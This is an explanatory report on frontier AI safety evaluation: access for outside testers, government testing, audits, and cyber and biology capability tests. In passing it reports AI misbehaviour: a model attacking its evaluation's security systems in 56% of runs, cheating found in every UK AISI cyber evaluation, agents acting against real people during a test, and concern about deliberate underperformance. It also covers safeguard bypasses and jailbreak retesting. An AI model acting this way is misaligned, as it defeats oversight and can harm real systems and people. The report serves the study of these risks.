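A new model is the most obvious reason to test. OpenAI tests every release its framework covers for each danger it tracks, and also tests models during development. Early tests leave time to act. OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical almost four weeks before release, when it could still tighten its research systems and strengthen the model's safeguards.

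A jump in capability can also trigger a new assessment. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (roughly, pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or automated research. The internal rule does not mention chemical or biological weapons, presumably because outsiders can't use an internal model, although they could if they stole it. Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

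Some developers retest a model after a fixed period, since better tools and prompts can bring out new abilities in an old model. Anthropic originally ran its evaluations every three months. According to an earlier version of its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round three days late. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Frequent testing can thus make tests less thorough, and a test with poor elicitation may give false reassurance even if it is finished on time.

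The current policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Each report must include evaluation results for the models it covers, but those results could come from an earlier round, so the policy doesn't require Anthropic to run every test again.

Thresholds can also change between rounds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new wording. A reader comparing conclusions about two models needs to check that both are based on the same definition.

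The frameworks give the least guidance on changes to safeguards. Anthropic must track noteworthy changes to the protections described in its Risk Reports and report them, generally in the next Risk Report, which might appear months later. The policy doesn't require an altered safeguard to pass a test first. OpenAI did retest its safeguards before releasing Astra, but as part of the launch rather than in response to a later change. It checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, then started a new wave of attacks.

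Incidents can reveal a danger that existing tests missed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI designed a test based on it, using the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation its agents had been working on. In the test, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

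METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and finds that nine included commitments on how often to evaluate models, while those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

### What each kind of access allows

How much access an outside tester needs depends on the job. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments distinguishes three jobs. Outsiders can check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its argument. They can test the model with their own methods. Or they can supply expertise and staff the developer lacks, which may produce a better test but doesn't give readers a second opinion on the developer's claims.

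*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the options. It treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate questions. An evaluator with excellent access to the model may still have too little time to use it.

Testers with ordinary public access use the same product as everyone else. They can test how well its safeguards work, but those safeguards may hide what the model could do without them. Usage limits may also prevent testers from making enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. Above all, they can't find a dangerous ability until customers already have it. Public access adds no security risk for the developer, and it leaves testers freest to publish. For example, a contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external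 testing* (2025) exempts non-commercial research on publicly available models from its confidentiality rules.

Testers who get an early version can warn the developer before release, but their results might not apply to the version that customers get. Early access also limits what testers can publish. Another excerpt from OpenAI's contracts treats everything a tester learns from a non-public model as confidential, and defines a non-public model as any version that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. A tester who examined an intermediate version might therefore need written permission to publish, even after a later version was released.

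Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so a version with reduced safeguards lets testers measure ability directly. If they also test the protected version, they can estimate how much the safeguards achieve. OpenAI gave models with and without safeguards to its outside testers in biology and cybersecurity. By default, however, it provides versions intended for the public, and it offers deeper access only when an evaluation requires it. Deeper access carries a considerable security risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use an unprotected model to carry out a cyberattack, and that a leak of what testers learned about the filters would help attackers get past them.

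A model's visible reasoning, the text it writes before answering, may show that it refused or held back on a task it could have solved. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to this text when they tested GPT-5, because some deliberate underperformance might be impossible to detect without it. But under the contract terms above, an unreleased model's reasoning is confidential output, so testers may not be able to quote the passage that convinced them.

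Still deeper access covers the model's internal workings. Log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model considers each possible next piece of text, make measurements less noisy. Activations, the internal signals produced as the model runs, can help testers find weaknesses they would miss if they saw only its answers. Testers with full access can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to see what it could do if someone altered it. These methods could expose trade secrets, because log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Full access could also let someone tamper with the model or steal its parameters.

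Transcripts and internal test results let outsiders check the developer's work without repeating it. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI estimated what attackers could do by training a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and records of the model's attempts with outside reviewers, who recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

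Such a review can show that a test was well designed and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Rerunning the test can catch them, but this requires a near-identical model and precise instructions for prompts and scoring. The forum suggests concentrating reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

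Evaluators with access to staff can ask about matters that the records leave open, such as why a team abandoned a test or whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. In November 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of access through a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four organisations assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. METR and Apollo Research are taking part, along with Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies their internal workings. The pilot's rules cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Working on site reduces the risk of leaks, but the evaluators depend on OpenAI's facilities and on its employees' willingness to talk.

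How much evaluators can do with any of these kinds of access depends on how long they have. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. That may be enough to run existing tests. With more than 20 working days, evaluators can design new tests for the model, repair faulty ones and run them again. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

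Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three levels, which they think correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The first level, which might suit a minor update, lets testers query the model and gives them minimal information. The second, which might suit a significant jump in capability, gives them access to some of the model's internals and substantial information. The third, which might suit, for example, a release that depends on the test results, gives them full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

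Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of the risks of giving evaluators access with techniques that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and secure reading rooms. They add that a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden on staff. These measures seem well suited to documents and limited queries. The comparison with other industries is weaker for a model's parameters, because nobody can withdraw a copy once someone has stolen it. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour letting evaluators work on the internals through a controlled interface, without holding the parameters.

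### Government testing

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge that companies and most private evaluators lack. This knowledge is particularly useful in testing for weapons risks, where a developer may not know which advice would help an attacker.

In the United States, CAISI tests models under agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, which built on earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified environments. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from elsewhere in government can take part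 through a joint task force.

On paper, this is better access than most private evaluators get, but the public learns much less from it. NIST's announcement gave the number of evaluations, but not the models or the results. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a bad result can lead to a change if the developer agrees. The government has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact and wants it to track how American AI compares with that of other countries. These roles give it interests beyond public safety, though neither makes its measurements unreliable.

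UK AISI also relies on voluntary arrangements. It is publicly funded, so it does not need fees from the companies it tests, but it depends on their cooperation for early access. The few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that even a large institute may have to fit its work into a company's release schedule.

The US government has also written a voluntary framework for evaluating new models. It follows an executive order that asks companies to show the government powerful models before they release them. On 3 August 2026 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework gives the government 30 days to preview a model. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, but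 the White House declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, so government testers who received full access on the first day would have as much time as the longest evaluations Charnock and colleagues describe. The usual reasons for keeping test items secret apply much less to the testing procedure. If the procedure is kept secret, outsiders can't tell which models qualify, whether a company has taken part, or what happens after a worrying result.

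### Who pays and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the result. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who relies on repeat business still has a reason not to upset a client. Evaluators who decline payment avoid this problem but have to find money elsewhere.

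Anthropic has stricter rules for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the choice of reviewer.

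These rules cover reviews of reports. Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at other times. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

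The two companies also differ on publication. The contract terms OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to submit their work for written approval. OpenAI says it uses this review to protect confidential information and check facts. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, but readers can't see what any evaluator removed or decided not to submit. A narrower rule would let a company correct errors and remove trade secrets but not block a report.

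Anthropic's policy for reviewers comes closer to that. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed publication without editorial control, but have reportedly sought significant control in private talks. An evaluator's contract is therefore better evidence of its independence than either company's public statements, but OpenAI's published terms make the contract confidential.

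The shortage of evaluators makes timing, access and independence harder to arrange. Developers can't easily replace an evaluator whose independence is in doubt, and a small evaluator may have to choose between testing two models released in the same week. Evaluators that work for several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another, which gives developers another reason to restrict what evaluators see. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the lack of technical standards also makes different evaluators' results difficult to compare.

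### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on the employees who talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

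The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens other staff. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages to METR, the rules in force at the time and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing. Clear written permission would help both sides. OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced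 five weeks later, have a protocol for discussions with employees. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches of its safety rules anonymously, and the company promises that no agreement with an employee will prevent them from raising safety concerns in public.

### From voluntary tests to required audits

Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it has kept its policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not focus on whether the company's judgments about risk are right.

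Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards, and may have to change the scope of the work soon afterwards.

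Illinois goes further by making audits a legal duty. Its law on frontier AI, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Other state laws concentrate on publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents. Developers covered by the Illinois law cannot abandon an audit because it proves awkward or expensive, as they could a voluntary one. The gap before 2028 gives auditors some time to hire and train the staff they will need if the six companies in the White House accord all seek auditors at once.

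## Testing the ability to carry out cyberattacks

Even when a model's safeguards are off, testers need tasks that resemble an attack. In cybersecurity they use four main kinds, listed here roughly in order of increasing cost and realism: knowledge questions, capture-the-flag tasks, multi-step attacks on cyber ranges, and searches for unknown flaws in real software. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute began in 2023 by probing models in chat and built harder tests as the models improved.

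Cyber testers have one advantage over most biology testers. They can let a model attempt the dangerous task itself, on computers they own.

### Questions and capture-the-flag tasks

Knowledge questions test what a model knows about subjects such as common types of software flaw. They are quick to mark and useful for identifying models that can't carry out attacks, since a model that lacks the basics is unlikely to break into anything. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can carry out an attack, because much of an attacker's work consists of trying things on a particular system and dealing with whatever goes wrong, which written questions don't test.

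In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to do that work itself. UK AISI calls its set of these tasks "narrow cyber tasks". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the set had 95 tasks when UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It had 96 by July. The tasks cover web exploitation, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

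UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need to complete them. The last column covers the 70 tasks that the institute uses to compare models with older ones.

| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
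| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Recent models get five attempts at each task. For its report on Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt in the two lower tiers and 50 million in the two upper ones. Models solve more tasks when a larger budget lets them work for longer.

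No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. For the GPT-5.5 evaluation, Digital Watch reports expert-level averages of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points separating it from GPT-5.5 in that evaluation, so these results don't show which of the two is better, though both were well ahead of the models before them.

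Capture-the-flag tasks leave out much of what a real attack involves. Each task isolates a particular skill, and its designer has planted a weakness, so a model that keeps searching will eventually look in the right place. Nobody is trying to stop the model either. Testers also have to check how the model got the answer, since UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

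### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

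UK AISI normally gives a model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. The two figures can give quite different impressions. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps but finished only 3 of its 10 attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18. Step counts measure progress before a model can finish, and partial progress may be useful to a human attacker who can continue from where the model gets stuck, but the model has taken over the network only if it completes every step.

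Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that comparison, averaged 16 steps. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports 3 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that reached the end |
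|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | None |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

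With only ten attempts per version, the rise from 3 successes to 6 could be partly luck. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, since no model had finished that range before. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change the institute's estimate of what frontier models can do. Readers therefore need to know which version a result for "Mythos Preview" refers to.

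The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test showed little about whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment.

The bigger problem is that these ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

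### The newest results

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. The institute ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off.

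Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Even allowing for the small sample, 12 successes out of 12 implies a true success rate of at least about 74%. But a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network.

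This is stronger evidence than success on The Last Ones, because the designers had not planted a route and the model had to find weaknesses itself. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It is still unknown how the model would have fared against defenders.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers some evidence on that by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of separate skills. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. On evasion (avoiding detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The two models were therefore almost equal at the skill that matters most when someone is watching, but their results differed completely on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could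 pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested models on a defended network. Each model got its own attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, without any supporting software. Half of the score depended on finding vulnerabilities in programs without seeing their source code, and the other half on how far the model advanced from first access to full control of the network, which only Claude Mythos achieved. Booz Allen based the scores on traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, and ignored the models' own accounts.

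Scoring from logs is useful because it keeps a model's overconfident report from counting as a success. The ranking of the models is less useful because, as stated in the article's title, a cheap piece of software erased it, and real attackers would add such software if it helped them.

### Searching for unknown flaws in real software

Simulated networks contain software that testers have chosen and set up, but the most realistic tests use software that people depend on. In some of these tests the model has to find the flaw, while in others it only has to exploit it.

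ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 known flaws to exploit in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All the flaws date from after 2023. A model earns credit for reaching milestones on the way to a working attack. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Testers can compare models' scores because every model faces the same flaws. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model could have found the flaws itself.

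Testers can also have a model search for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. No flaws are planted, and the target has whatever protections its makers gave it. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days during a test with known flaws and used them as part of an attack. OpenAI said it was disclosing both to the maintainers. Fortune describes the test as an OpenAI benchmark called ExploitBench with 20 high-severity vulnerabilities. This description does not match the Carnegie Mellon version, so scores from the two may not be comparable.

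Over two weeks, UK AISI's engineers and security staff used several frontier models to search for unknown flaws in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. The case shows that models can find weaknesses that a security-conscious organisation has missed. It is weaker evidence of what an outside attacker could do, because the institute's own experts guided the work.

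When a model finds a flaw in real software, the result is convincing because a maintainer can confirm it. Failures are hard to interpret, since the software may not contain a flaw that anyone could find with the same effort. Testers also can't easily repeat the test with the next model, because maintainers will have fixed the flaws the last one found. An attack on one program is only part of an operation against an organisation, which also involves choosing targets, getting in and staying unnoticed.

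The evidence on Astra shows why testers need more than one kind of test. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at its High cyber threshold and later placed Astra at Critical. The Zero Energy results fit that distinction well. But the definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Attacks on real software, such as Astra's 41-hour attempt on the browser, better support OpenAI's rating.

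### Task length as a measure of progress

Pass rates are hard to compare over time because testers keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones. UK AISI therefore also measures the length of the tasks models can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need to do them. The method comes from METR.

It works in three steps:

1. Each narrow task gets a human completion time. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
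2. The testers run a model on all the tasks and estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it would still succeed 80% of the time is its "time horizon" at 80% reliability.
3. They plot the horizons of the best models against time and fit an exponential curve, which gives a doubling time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, measured by how long tasks take an expert rather than how long the model works. UK AISI would therefore expect it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

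The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI used a 50% success rate and found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. An attacker who can easily try again may be content with 50%, but one who has only one chance would care more about the horizon at 80% or higher.

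UK AISI most recently estimated that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The revision raised the estimated growth from a little under threefold a year to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. UK AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend.

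Other groups get similar figures. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, according to UK AISI. A Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The three groups' estimates are not independent, because they all use METR's method and test many of the same models. But UK AISI's estimate does not depend on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

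The measure is now close to its upper limit. UK AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its narrow tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when UK AISI removed the token limit. Without tasks long enough for a model to fail, testers can't measure where its reliability starts to fall. The token limit keeps the measure usable by lowering scores, but as a result the published horizons understate what the models can do. UK AISI has since found that raising such limits also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

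Even a precise doubling time would not be enough to predict when models could attack a particular kind of organisation, because the time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks without defenders. Working inside a monitored network may demand different skills from solving a puzzle, even if both take 12 hours.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring. Defenders can therefore use the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones to roughly estimate how long they have before attackers get unrestricted access to today's strongest abilities.

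In July 2026 UK AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks and came out five months after it.

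DeepSeek V4-Pro's range result fits the headline less well. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. So V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has so few of them, and because it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Both weaknesses matter to an organisation worried about autonomous attacks.

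The estimate could also overstate the closed models' lead, because UK AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models. But the gap might have widened, because as of July no open-weight model it had tested had matched the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. A full 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would partly make up for a lower success rate, but they would not help with a step that the model can never get past.

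UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights within days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the institutes updated in August, compares the model with GLM-5.2 and the most cyber-capable American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
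|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Its average was slightly better than the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out about five months earlier, so Kimi K3's result on this range fits the 4-to-7-month estimate. Kimi K3 was more clearly behind on ExploitBench, where it never reached the most serious outcome, so a single overall figure for the gap would hide the difference between the two tests.

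The institutes also place models on a common scale of cyber ability, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points higher. Other models' positions are based on many tasks in several areas, but the way the testers had to host Kimi K3 limited what they could run, so its position is based only on ExploitBench. Its position is therefore less certain, and could be misleading if Kimi K3 is better at other kinds of attack.

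The American models had their safeguards off for these tests, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model, whatever further testing might reveal.

By December, openly available models had become more skilled again. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, while Mythos 5 dates from June. Open models therefore lagged by about as long as before, but they had now passed the level reached in the jumps of April. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

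### From test result to release: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how the results of cyber testing can affect a model's release, and how much of the reasoning the public sees at the time.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a model report dated the same day, it called the model its most capable so far and described "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Anthropic did not release the model generally, but gave selected users access through Project Glasswing, which the research group Epoch AI describes as an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Anthropic also published results from having the model search for zero-days.

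UK AISI tested the model before deployment and published its results after the announcement. The results supported Anthropic's claim of a large improvement, particularly on The Last Ones, but did not show that the model could defeat a well-defended organisation. In May, after Anthropic had made its decision, the institute reported that a newer version was stronger still, which added to the outside evidence for caution.

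Anthropic researchers gave a fuller explanation on 22 May in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one worried them more than its skill at finding complex vulnerabilities. High capture-the-flag scores would not have shown this ability, because such tasks test skills one at a time.

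A reader can assess this reasoning but, without a cyber threshold in Anthropic's framework, can't check the decision against a rule.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence set out one of their main arguments, that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. UK AISI's results support the comparison of abilities. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because only weeks had passed and serious intrusions can go unnoticed for a long time. The public version of GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, although UK AISI's experts found a way past an earlier version of them.

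Anthropic restricted access to its whole model, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, to the general public in late April and relied on safeguards. It restricted only a specialised cyber version, which it began offering in a limited preview on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

GPT-5.5 became generally available about two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. If Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, competition kept it short, though attackers who used GPT-5.5 still had to get past its safeguards.

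Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI calls its improvements on cyber benchmarks modest. By September, Anthropic had adopted the split between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This lets it sell Fable to the public without giving everyone the model's full cyber abilities, as long as Fable's safeguards hold.

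## Testing the ability to help with biological weapons

Unlike cyber testers, biology testers can't safely try out the dangerous task itself, so they substitute harmless tasks that they believe require much the same knowledge or skill.

Biological testing is slower and less direct than cyber testing. Laboratory work takes weeks and requires equipment and manual work, so a realistic test has to involve people. Testers then have to separate what the model contributed from what the participants could have done without it.

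Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest checking stand-in tasks against one another. Before drawing conclusions from a task, researchers would have to show that it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in that performance. This would expose a bad stand-in, but it would not show that even the most realistic harmless task predicts the ability to help with a real weapon. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focuses on the same gap between what tests measure and real-world risk.

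### Question sets

An exam is the cheapest substitute for directly testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment might have failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the harder version, which requires every correct answer. Experts scored 22% with 15 to 30 minutes per question and free use of the internet, and biology novices with the internet scored 5%. In the test's original study, the best model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

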